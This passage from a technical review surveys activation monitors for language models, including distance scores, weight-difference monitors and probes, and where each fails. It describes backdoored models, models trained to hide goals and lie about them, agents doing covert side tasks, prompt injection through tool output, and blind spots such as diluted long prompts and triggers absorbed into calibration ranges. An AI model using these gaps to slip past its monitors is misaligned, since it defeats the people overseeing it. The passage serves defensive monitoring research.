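The paper gives no true positive rates at low false positive rates for language models, and its tests, with 313 normal prompts each, were too small to measure them. Even a detector that flagged none of those prompts could have a real false positive rate of about 1%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, a threshold that flags 5% of trusted examples. If 1 request in 10,000 were bad, only about one alarm in 500 would be real, even if the monitor caught every backdoor. They propose using the method as a second check on inputs flagged by an activation monitor that uses less compute, which would reduce false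 alarms. But the first monitor would have to catch the backdoor, and most of the activation detectors could barely detect the one with the contextual trigger.

### When the outputs look alike

A further experiment comes closer to the intended use. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models that answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. In the arithmetic task, the model judges whether a sum is true or false. It judges correctly if the prompt names Alice, but if the prompt names Bob, it first adds one to the leading digit of the right answer, so it accepts 12 + 14 = 36.

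Both characters answer only "True" or "False", and they often agree. For 12 + 14 = 50, each would say "False", but the model compares 50 with 26 for Alice and with 36 for Bob. A filter that reads only the answers could not tell the two apart.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a trusted set that contained only Alice prompts, treated Bob prompts as anomalies, and obtained an AUROC of 1.0. In a map of the correlations, the inputs grouped first by answer and then by character within each answer. This suggests the losses carry information about how the model reached its answer, and that the results on backdoors are not due only to the fixed reply.

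This only partly answers the objection. The score came from the offline version, which had all the Bob prompts at once. The name "Bob" appears in every anomalous prompt, so a text filter on the input would separate the two groups perfectly. There was also no activation detector for comparison, though other work suggests one would have done well. Mallen and colleagues' own anomaly detector flagged untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that activation detectors typically have very high AUROCs on arithmetic tasks and mixed results on others, such as judging a text's sentiment. Those other tasks would better test whether the online version of the loss-based score detects anything that activations miss.

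## Distance scores on activations and anomaly detection without labels

Most of the activation detectors that did worse than the loss-based method in the previous section measure the distance between an input's activations and those of trusted examples. They are a simple approach to mechanistic anomaly detection, a hard problem that Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC posed in November 2022.

### Outputs that arise for an unusual reason

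Christiano and Xu start with a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as whether the predicted video in the vault example still shows the diamond. On trusted examples, this number varies around its average for normal reasons. For a new input, the monitor has to determine how much of the difference from the average is due to those same reasons.

ARC hoped to solve this with formal explanations of the model's behaviour, but had no adequate definition of an explanation. Distance scores avoid needing one by assuming that an unusual reason will produce unusual activations, which is not always true.

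Even a perfect detector would raise some unwanted alarms. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, and the model later plans a clever defence against a real robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason. Christiano warns that a detector might flag this plan as readily as a tampered camera.

He suggests backdoors as a clean first test, followed by more natural cases. For example, a character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the model has not learned the answer, or because the model predicts that the character would not know it.

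### Mahalanobis distance

The standard distance score is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations at one layer for the new input, and μ is the average of the trusted examples' activations at that layer. Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted examples' activations, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Fitting μ and Σ requires only trusted examples.

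Suppose a layer has two activations that average (5, 3) on trusted inputs. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Two new inputs, with activations (6, 4) and (6, 2), are both an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the average. In the first, both activations are higher than usual, which is common, and the Mahalanobis distance is 1.05. In the second, one is higher and the other lower, which is rare, and the Mahalanobis distance is 3.16. A threshold of 2 would flag only the second input, although each of its activations is within its normal range.

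For an image classifier, the usual version fits a separate average for each class but one shared covariance matrix, and scores an image by its distance to the nearest average. This treats the activations of every class as a normal distribution with the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that this assumption fails for many networks. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the score missed 58.2% of unfamiliar images on one strong ImageNet classifier but 31.3% on another that was slightly less accurate.

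They traced the problem to the length of the activation vector, which varied much more than it would under a normal distribution. Images with short vectors got small distances whether or not they were familiar. This helps explain why the score often misses plain black images, which tend to produce small activations. Scaling every vector to length 1 before fitting consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

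Other activation scores do not assume a normal distribution. The local outlier factor compares how densely trusted examples surround the input with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. A method called TED ranks an input's neighbours at each layer and looks for unusual changes in the ranking between layers. Autoencoder methods train a small network to compress and rebuild trusted activations, then flag inputs whose activations it rebuilds badly.

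### Alice, Bob and the problem with names

The most thorough test of these scores on language models uses the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In one of the 12 tasks, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's rule depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

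The detector learned only from Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, then had to distinguish Bob's prompts from Alice's among the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer, combined the probes' outputs into one list, and computed that list's Mahalanobis distance. This detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95.

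The name alone was enough to identify Bob, so EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the experiments, made the test harder by using 16 names that call for Alice's behaviour and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 others from each group, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of Bob.

The original detector did significantly worse on the new test. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports the same for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Adding names raised the AUROC only on modular addition. On the other tasks, it left the AUROC unchanged or lowered it, often by a lot. The earlier result was therefore probably due in part to the names.

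### Adding gradients through attributions

EleutherAI also tried a signal that mixes activations with gradients. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if one component's activation were replaced by its average:

effect ≈ (average activation − actual activation) · (gradient of the answer with respect to that activation)

The "answer" is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The gradient shows how the answer responds to a change in an activation rather than a parameter, but it still requires a backward pass. EleutherAI's idea was that a change somewhere in the model might switch the answer from Bob's to Alice's. The estimated effects for each attention head could then reveal Bob's way of answering.

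The team scored attributions and activations with the same distance measures, so this is one of the few fair comparisons between the two. The table shows the average AUROC across the tasks.

| Signal | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
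| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Activations are better on Llama, and the two signals are about equal on Mistral. In an earlier write-up by EleutherAI, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 on activations and 0.805 on attributions, so which signal ranks higher on Mistral depends on the version of the experiment.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are Mahalanobis results for Mistral from the earlier write-up, with the scores from all layers combined.

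| Task | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.988 | 0.666 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.568 | 0.908 |

On the last task, attributions detected an anomaly that the distance between activations almost completely missed. The simple combinations of the two signals that EleutherAI tried did not do well on all four tasks, although a monitor with both signals should in theory. Joining the two lists before computing the distance gave an average AUROC of 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. On the implication task, joining the lists lowered the AUROC to 0.468, worse than either signal alone.

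Switching to a different activation score made little difference. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, both computed on activations, correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two scores succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions was only 0.60.

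Two other methods did badly on Mistral. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions averaged 0.642, and a measure of how much the answer changed when the question was rephrased averaged 0.506.

The best detector worked offline and used the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. It searched for directions in which the test inputs' activations varied more than those of the trusted examples, and averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

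### Why the scores failed on Llama

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B while developing its detectors, then tested them on it. The arithmetic results held up, but every method did poorly on the other tasks. On the population task, the average AUROC over all detectors fell from 0.909 on Mistral to 0.494 on Llama.

The failure on Llama is partly explained by three tasks on which the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor on city populations and text sentiment, where Llama had learned to do so. The population task was also flawed because the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. The detectors worked on Mistral despite this flaw, so it can't fully explain the failure on Llama.

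EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations, predicted the results well. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's. Calculating the ratio requires labelled examples of both behaviours, so a defender looking for an unknown anomaly cannot use it to predict whether a distance score will work.

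A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. The AUROC compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, but both may be far from the easy, trusted questions that define normal behaviour. If the distances were around 3 for the trusted questions, 10 for Alice's hard questions and 12 for Bob's, the AUROC could be close to 1, but a threshold that flagged 1% of the trusted questions would flag nearly all of the hard ones, including Alice's. EleutherAI found that hard questions shifted the activations on some tasks, and Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold could be difficult.

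EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat methods that use only activations. After the Llama tests, EleutherAI called the results "discouraging" and gave the work lower priority. Its final paper says such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but no detector worked across all models and tasks.

### Using the weights to choose directions

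A distance score treats a deviation in any direction of activation space as a possible sign of trouble. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the model's weights to narrow down which directions to monitor. The method assumes that the suspect behaviour entered the model during fine-tuning and that the defender has the weights from before and after.

Before deployment, the method subtracts the old weights from the new ones in two weight matrices per layer, both of which write directly to the model's main stream of activations. It then uses singular value decomposition to split each difference into a sum of outer products, ordered by size. Each outer product has an input direction and an output direction, and the method keeps the output directions of the 20 largest outer products for each matrix.

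Suppose fine-tuning changed a small table of weights by adding (0.3, 0.4) to its first row and (0.6, 0.8) to its second. For the input (1, 2), the change adds (1.1, 2.2) to the output, which is 1.1 times (1, 2). For any other input it also adds some multiple of (1, 2), so fine-tuning could have moved the output only along that direction. In plain gradient descent, the total weight change is a sum of parameter gradients, each multiplied by the step size, so such directions summarise the gradients that created the behaviour.

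At runtime, the monitor needs no gradients. It computes the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and it keeps the lowest and highest values seen for each direction on normal traffic. It treats an input as suspicious if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range.

The false positive rate has an upper bound if the traffic does not change over time. Among n normal inputs, the newest is as likely as any other to have the lowest value along a given direction, and the same is true of the highest. Its chance of falling outside the range of the earlier inputs is therefore 2/n for one direction, and at most about 2t/n for t directions. With 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, the bound is 2%.

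### Results and limits

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama-2 7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, covering nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the conversations with a trigger. The false positive rate on ordinary chats was below 1% in every case. Even with a false positive rate of 0.5%, only about one alarm in 50 would be real if 1 request in 10,000 contained a trigger.

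The exception was a model with three possible triggers, where the monitor flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan blame two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic and so had already widened the ranges. But when they trained a similar model with three rare triggers, the figure rose only to 70%.

If someone uses a backdoor while the monitor is learning its ranges, the backdoor could escape detection in the same way. The published method also widens a range after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger might go unflagged unless the operator excludes flagged inputs from the range updates.

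The monitor also worked on behaviour with no fixed trigger. It was tested on three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to suppress certain knowledge or harmful content. It flagged 91% of questions about the suppressed topic for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to block harmful content, but only 36% for one trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking.

For comparison, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far fine-tuning had moved each input's activations, regardless of direction. At a false positive rate of about 2%, this score caught 97% of triggered prompts on one model but only 12% on another, while their own method caught at least 98% on all five models tested. The simpler score also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, because safety training had moved their activations too. Their method could distinguish the backdoor from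 the safety training because it monitors separate directions.

They reject most activation methods on the grounds that these need examples of the backdoor. The Mahalanobis distance needs no such examples, but they did not include it in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the weights improve on an ordinary distance score.

The method cannot detect behaviour that the model had before fine-tuning, and Zhong and Raghunathan say it is not robust to an adversary who knows about it. It also needs the original weights, which a company monitoring its own model will have but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the final weights alone, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models, but on another it caught only 7%, even with a false positive rate of about 10%.

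## Probes for high-stakes conversations

Designers who have labelled examples of what they are looking for can train an activation probe instead of using a distance score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. These include requests for help with a crime and patients' questions about chest pain. The user may have done nothing wrong, so an alarm means only that the conversation deserves a closer look.

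### Training a probe and pooling its scores

Designers train the probe on texts labelled high-stakes or low-stakes. They run each text through the model and save the activations at one layer. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. This layer produces 8,192 numbers for each token. They then fitted a logistic regression, which assigns each number a weight based on the training data. A token's score is the weighted sum θ · a, where θ is the list of weights and a is the token's list of activations. The sigmoid function turns a score into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, 2 becoming 88% and −2 becoming 12%.

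A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 lists of activations but only one label, so the probe has to combine its token scores into one score. Mean pooling takes the average. Softmax pooling gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, in proportion to exp(score/φ), where φ is a temperature. Attention pooling learns a second list of weights, θ_q, and weights each token in proportion to exp(θ_q · a), where a is the token's list of activations. The probe can then learn how much a token matters separately from whether it suggests the conversation is high-stakes.

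Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains one harmful sentence of 20 tokens. Each token in that sentence scores 6, and every other token scores −2. For attention pooling, suppose also that θ_q · a is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest.

| Pooling | Total weight on the harmful sentence | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | −1.84 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 9% | −1.27 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 98% | 5.87 |
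| Attention | 75% | 4.01 |

The mean almost completely hides the sentence. So does the softmax at a temperature of 5, the setting McKenzie and colleagues used, although the softmax's effect in a real probe depends on how large the scores are. Taking the highest score would give 6, but then one wrongly scored word could trigger a false alarm.

In tests on high-stakes conversations, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Probes that used only the last token did consistently worse, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The best choice varies with the task. In EleutherAI's *attention probes*, mean pooling beat the last token on one group of datasets and lost to it on another, while attention pooling beat the mean on most datasets. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token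 best for recognising environmental topics. For social and governance topics, the best method was to take the highest value of each activation across all tokens and classify the resulting list. Attention pooling has trouble with very long inputs, a problem newer probe designs try to fix.

### Synthetic training data and realistic tests

McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples. Their first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so they switched to a method with more steps. GPT-4o first described pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her students either find that a chemical plant is polluting the sea or lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language. The team removed ambiguous examples and those with the most revealing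 words. Vocabulary still remained a strong clue, and the paper reports that a classifier using only word counts got 88.9% of the training data right.

The six test sets differed a lot from this material. They contained medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, hostile prompts in several languages, conversations with harmful requests, and synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o also labeled the test sets. Human reviewers agreed with its labels 87% of the time and with one another 78%.

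The probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over the six sets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test data. Probes on the smaller models Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.913 and 0.887. The test was easier than real traffic in one respect, because the team had removed conversations with middling stakes, which are the hardest to classify.

McKenzie and colleagues also prompted or fine-tuned separate language models to judge the same text. The probe did better than prompted models with 8 and 12 billion weights and a fine-tuned model with 12 billion, but worse than a fine-tuned model with 8 billion. The fine-tuned 12-billion model may have done badly because the team had not found good training settings for it. Llama-3.3-70B did better than the probe when prompted to judge the text itself, with an AUROC of 0.929. Another table in the paper lists that figure as 0.970 and the prompted 8-billion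 model's as 0.916 instead of 0.877, which makes it level with the probe. The paper does not explain the difference. By either table, the probe roughly matches a monitor of about 8 to 12 billion weights, with far less extra computation. This is partly because it reads the activations of a much larger model, which has already processed the conversation.

McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the traffic to be monitored raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any other monitor's. But they did not fine-tune the other monitors on the same examples, which might have improved them as much.

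### Strict thresholds and combined monitors

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If 1 in 100 conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms and 36% of the language model's would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, because it misses far fewer high-stakes conversations at that setting.

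They tested this idea with a cascade. The probe scored every conversation, and a language model then judged those with scores closest to the median, where the probe was presumably least certain. For these conversations, the final score was the average of the probe's and the model's scores. With a fine-tuned model of 8 billion weights judging 40% of the conversations, the cascade did as well as that model judging all of them. Even a fine-tuned model with 1 billion weights, which was worse than the probe, improved the results, so the two must make partly different mistakes. A prompted model of the same size made the results much worse. No cascade beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B used alone.

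The rule for choosing uncertain cases works better on this test than it would on real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1% were high-stakes, the median conversation would be clearly harmless, and the rule would send the larger model clearly harmless conversations instead of uncertain ones. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in a deployed system.

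More recent probes have done better at strict thresholds. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 150,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a secret task alongside the user's task. After each step, the monitoring system added a question about whether the agent had done anything it was not asked to do, and the probe read the activations at that point. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret steps than Kimi K3, a large language model that read the agent's actions. However, the team set each threshold on the same steps it used to measure detection, which a monitor in real use cannot do.

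### What the probe has learned

McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to see what misled their probe. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". Jokes lowered the score of serious requests, and so did ethical language, as in a prompt that recommended "responsible money laundering". The probe missed a request involving a signal jammer because attention pooling put more weight on "research" and "purposes" than on "jammer", even though the token scores for "jammer" were high. Still, the probe does more than count words, since a classifier based on word statistics and trained on the same examples did far worse on the realistic test sets.

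Other probes depend much more on surface features. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activations at the last layer to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but a simple classifier based on short word sequences usually exceeded 95% too. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, the probes recognised between 0% and 43% as malicious. These rates depend on a fixed threshold, so the probes may still have ranked harmful prompts above ordinary ones, even if they missed many at that threshold.

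Wang, Wei and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt with innocent content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. Rewording the innocent versions restored accuracy to between 83% and 100%, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with about 13% for GradSafe on a different model. Access to activations is clearly not enough if the training data let a probe separate the classes by style. McKenzie and colleagues' matched pairs make that harder, which may be one reason their probe transferred better.

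Hollinsworth and colleagues provide evidence that activations can reveal something important that the text does not, a question McKenzie and colleagues leave open. They used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another, so a monitor that sees only the text cannot tell whether the model is lying. Probes distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the eight versions.

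But a simpler signal did just as well. After the denial, the team asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. An operator could therefore get the information missing from the text from the model's output probabilities, without a probe.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports a similar overlap for linear probes trained to predict a model's loss on each token of ordinary text. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. This fell to 0.289 after controlling for the model's confidence (the probability of its top token) and the size of the activations. Over 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, and between 44% and 76% for individual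 models, so most of the probes' signal was already visible in the output.

After the controls, the remaining correlation was 0.286 for Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.091 for the 3B version and 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with copies saved throughout training, the signal was strong early on and mostly disappeared later, even as the model's predictions improved.

The practical gain was small even where the signal remained. When the probe and the confidence score each flagged 10% of tokens in GPT-2, the errors caught by the probe but missed by the confidence score made up 10.8% of all errors, compared with 8.1% for a random score. "Errors" here are tokens with above-median loss, not false or harmful statements. On fluent falsehoods, the probes performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.568.

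A model can be equally confident about a recipe and a drug dose, so these results do not mean that output confidence makes up 60% of a high-stakes probe's signal. Carmichael found almost no independent signal about loss in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, yet McKenzie and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.887 for high stakes from the same model. A model can evidently keep one kind of information in readable form while losing another. Designers of any probe can still use Carmichael's check to measure what the probe adds to the model's own output.

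### When a good score supports an alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, turned this kind of check into a wider audit of activation monitors for AI agents. The audit requires designers to specify eight things:

- what the monitor predicts
- what information is visible without the activations at that moment
- which examples belong to the same case, so that none appears in both training and test data
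- when the monitor reads its score
- what counts as one unit for false alarms, such as a step or a whole task
- which rival monitor it has to beat
- how the designers set the threshold
- what the monitor and its alarms cost

The unit used to measure a monitor's false positive rate matters because false alarms accumulate across steps. If the rate is 5% per step and errors are independent, the monitor will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks.

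Setting the threshold also takes more harmless examples than designers may expect. If they set it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95 to the power of m. Getting that bound below 5% takes at least 59 cases. Limiting the false positive rate to 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000.

Gao recognises three levels of evidence. At the first, a probe ranks new examples well. At the second, it also improves a competitive monitor that already has the visible information. The third, which justifies an actual alarm, requires a threshold set on separate data, a false positive rate that stays within its limit on the test data, enough test cases, a minimum detection rate and a statement of the costs.

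He applied these criteria to four tests, including one on data from McKenzie and colleagues. The table shows the activation monitor's AUROC and the share of bad cases it caught with a threshold set for a false positive rate of at most 5%. In the third test, a case counts as caught if the monitor flags at least one unsafe attempt among ten tries at the same task.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, activations | Caught: visible information | Caught: activations | Caught: both |
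|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.945 | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| The model will refuse | 0.934 | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.803 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

In the first two tests, adding activations to the visible information clearly helped. On the high-stakes data, it raised the detection rate from 38% to 64%, though AUROC rose only from 0.940 to 0.957. The monitor without activations used only word features there, so a language model reading the same text might have done as well as the combined monitor. Gao set the threshold using only 69 harmless cases, which made it very strict. The combined monitor flagged 0.7% of harmless test cases, well below the 5% limit.

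The third test used an agent that had read a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Activations added nothing to the visible information. With a 10% limit on harmless cases flagged, the activation monitor flagged 18.7% of them, which suggests that the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold. A version of the monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% limit. In the fourth test, Gao had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set a threshold for either the 5% or the 10% limit.

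The first two monitors reached the second level, the other two reached only the first, and none qualified for an actual alarm. This is partly due to the audit's rules. Gao chose the 80% minimum detection rate himself, and the first two monitors could not have reached the top level even with better detection, because he had not fixed the required number of test cases in advance. Both agent tests also used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about what a better probe on a larger model could do.

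## Probes in production on Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both run activation probes on public models and have described how they built the probes. Their hardest problems were very long prompts and false alarms on ordinary traffic. Both companies paired the probe with a language model that checks some of its decisions.

### The Gemini test

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because a student who asks how hackers broke into Equifax in 2017 uses much the same words as someone planning a similar attack, and both sound like programmers with an ordinary question.

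The team trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. Only 41 were multi-turn attacks, conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious. The test prompts were more varied, and some were extremely long because the team combined a short request with whole codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

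The test also included "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions and conversations that resemble attacks. Some of the test groups were small. The published percentages imply 231 long attacks, 149 hard-negative questions and 61 hard-negative conversations.

To compare monitors, the team combined the error rates on all these groups into a weighted average:

- false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50
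- missed attacks have a weight of 5
- false alarms on hard negatives have a weight of 2

In the weighted error, one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The reasoning is that attacks are very rare, and that an occasional false alarm on a question about hacking is acceptable. Each probe used the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on a separate set of short prompts.

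### Why long prompts defeat ordinary probes

The table shows how six probes did on the long prompts, together with their weighted error over the whole test.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention pooling | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
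| Attention, highest single token | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The first two probes are the standard designs, and they missed almost every long attack. The linear probe was a weak baseline in general because the team had tuned the training settings for larger probes. But attention pooling missed only 9.98% of short attacks, so it missed the long ones because of their length.

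In the previous section's example, a 1,000-token text contained a harmful sentence of 20 tokens. Each token in that sentence scored 6, and every other token scored −2. Attention pooling gave the sentence 75% of the weight, for a pooled score of 4.01. If the text grows to 900,000 tokens and nothing else changes, the sentence gets 0.3% of the weight and the pooled score falls to −1.97. Each harmful token still has about 148 times the weight of a harmless one, but there are now 45,000 harmless tokens for every harmful one.

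Taking the highest score of any single token solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of being flagged. In the test, this kind of probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

### The highest window

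The selected probe averages the scores within short windows, then takes the highest average. For the window that ends at token t, the score is

window score = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summed over the ten tokens from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. The probe outputs the highest window score in the prompt. It computes this score with ten sets of learned weights, called heads, which can respond to different signs of an attack.

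In the example, any window that falls inside the harmful sentence scores 6, however long the rest of the prompt is. A single harmless token that scores 6 by accident has much less effect. If the nine other tokens in its window score −2 and all ten have equal attention weights, the window's average is −1.2. The moving average in the table gives half its weight to the newest token, so the same token would raise it to 2. This may explain why the moving average flagged many more harmless long prompts than the selected probe did, though the two also differed in other ways.

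Each token's activations also reflect the text before it, so a ten-token window can capture information from earlier in the prompt. Even so, the method probably suits attacks in which the harmful request is concentrated in one place, as it was in the long test prompts. The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, where the malicious purpose emerges gradually, but this could also be because the training data contained few such attacks.

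Training on long prompts also worked, giving ordinary attention pooling the lowest overall error of any probe, but it took 22 times the resources. The selected probe came close to that error after training only on the shorter prompts. On public datasets where the training and test texts were alike, ordinary attention pooling did as well as any of the newer designs, so the windows help mainly when the monitored prompts are much longer than the training prompts.

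Kramár and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring versions. It generated about 2,500 probe designs, starting from attention pooling. Early in the run, it independently produced a design that takes a maximum over tokens. Its final design had an overall error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the selected probe's.

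Luck in training also affects these figures. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation prompts. On average, the kept version's test error was 0.8 percentage points lower than a typical version's. Changing the design mattered more, since a typical version of the best design had an error about 4 points lower than a typical version of the linear probe that averages all tokens.

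### Probes against prompted language models

The obvious alternative is to give a language model the prompt and ask whether the user wants help with an attack. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used this way.

| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
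| Hard-negative questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Hard-negative conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Overall error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall error also covers two sets of jailbreaks. In one, a language model rewrote the attacks as stories, and the probe missed 42.46% while Flash missed 20.65%. In the other, which used publicly known jailbreak methods, the probe missed 2.41% and Flash 8.74%. Flash does better overall, mainly because it misses fewer rewritten and multi-turn attacks and raises fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. The probe is better at recognising harmless security questions, which it had seen in training.

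In Kramár and colleagues' results table, one version of their probe beat only one of the language models they tested, although they write that it outperforms all of them. That version had an error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2.21%. The model it beat, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is smaller, had an error of 3.71% and missed 55% of the long attacks.

The ranking depends on the weights. An earlier version of the measure gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5, and on that version the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The published totals are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights equally to the nine published error rates gives 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. The published totals must therefore include some further adjustment, although Flash has a lower error than the selected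 probe in both sets of totals.

Neither monitor could block requests on its own without also blocking many harmless ones. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 in 80 of the probe's alarms on short prompts would be real, and about 1 in 34 of Flash's.

### Sending uncertain cases to Flash

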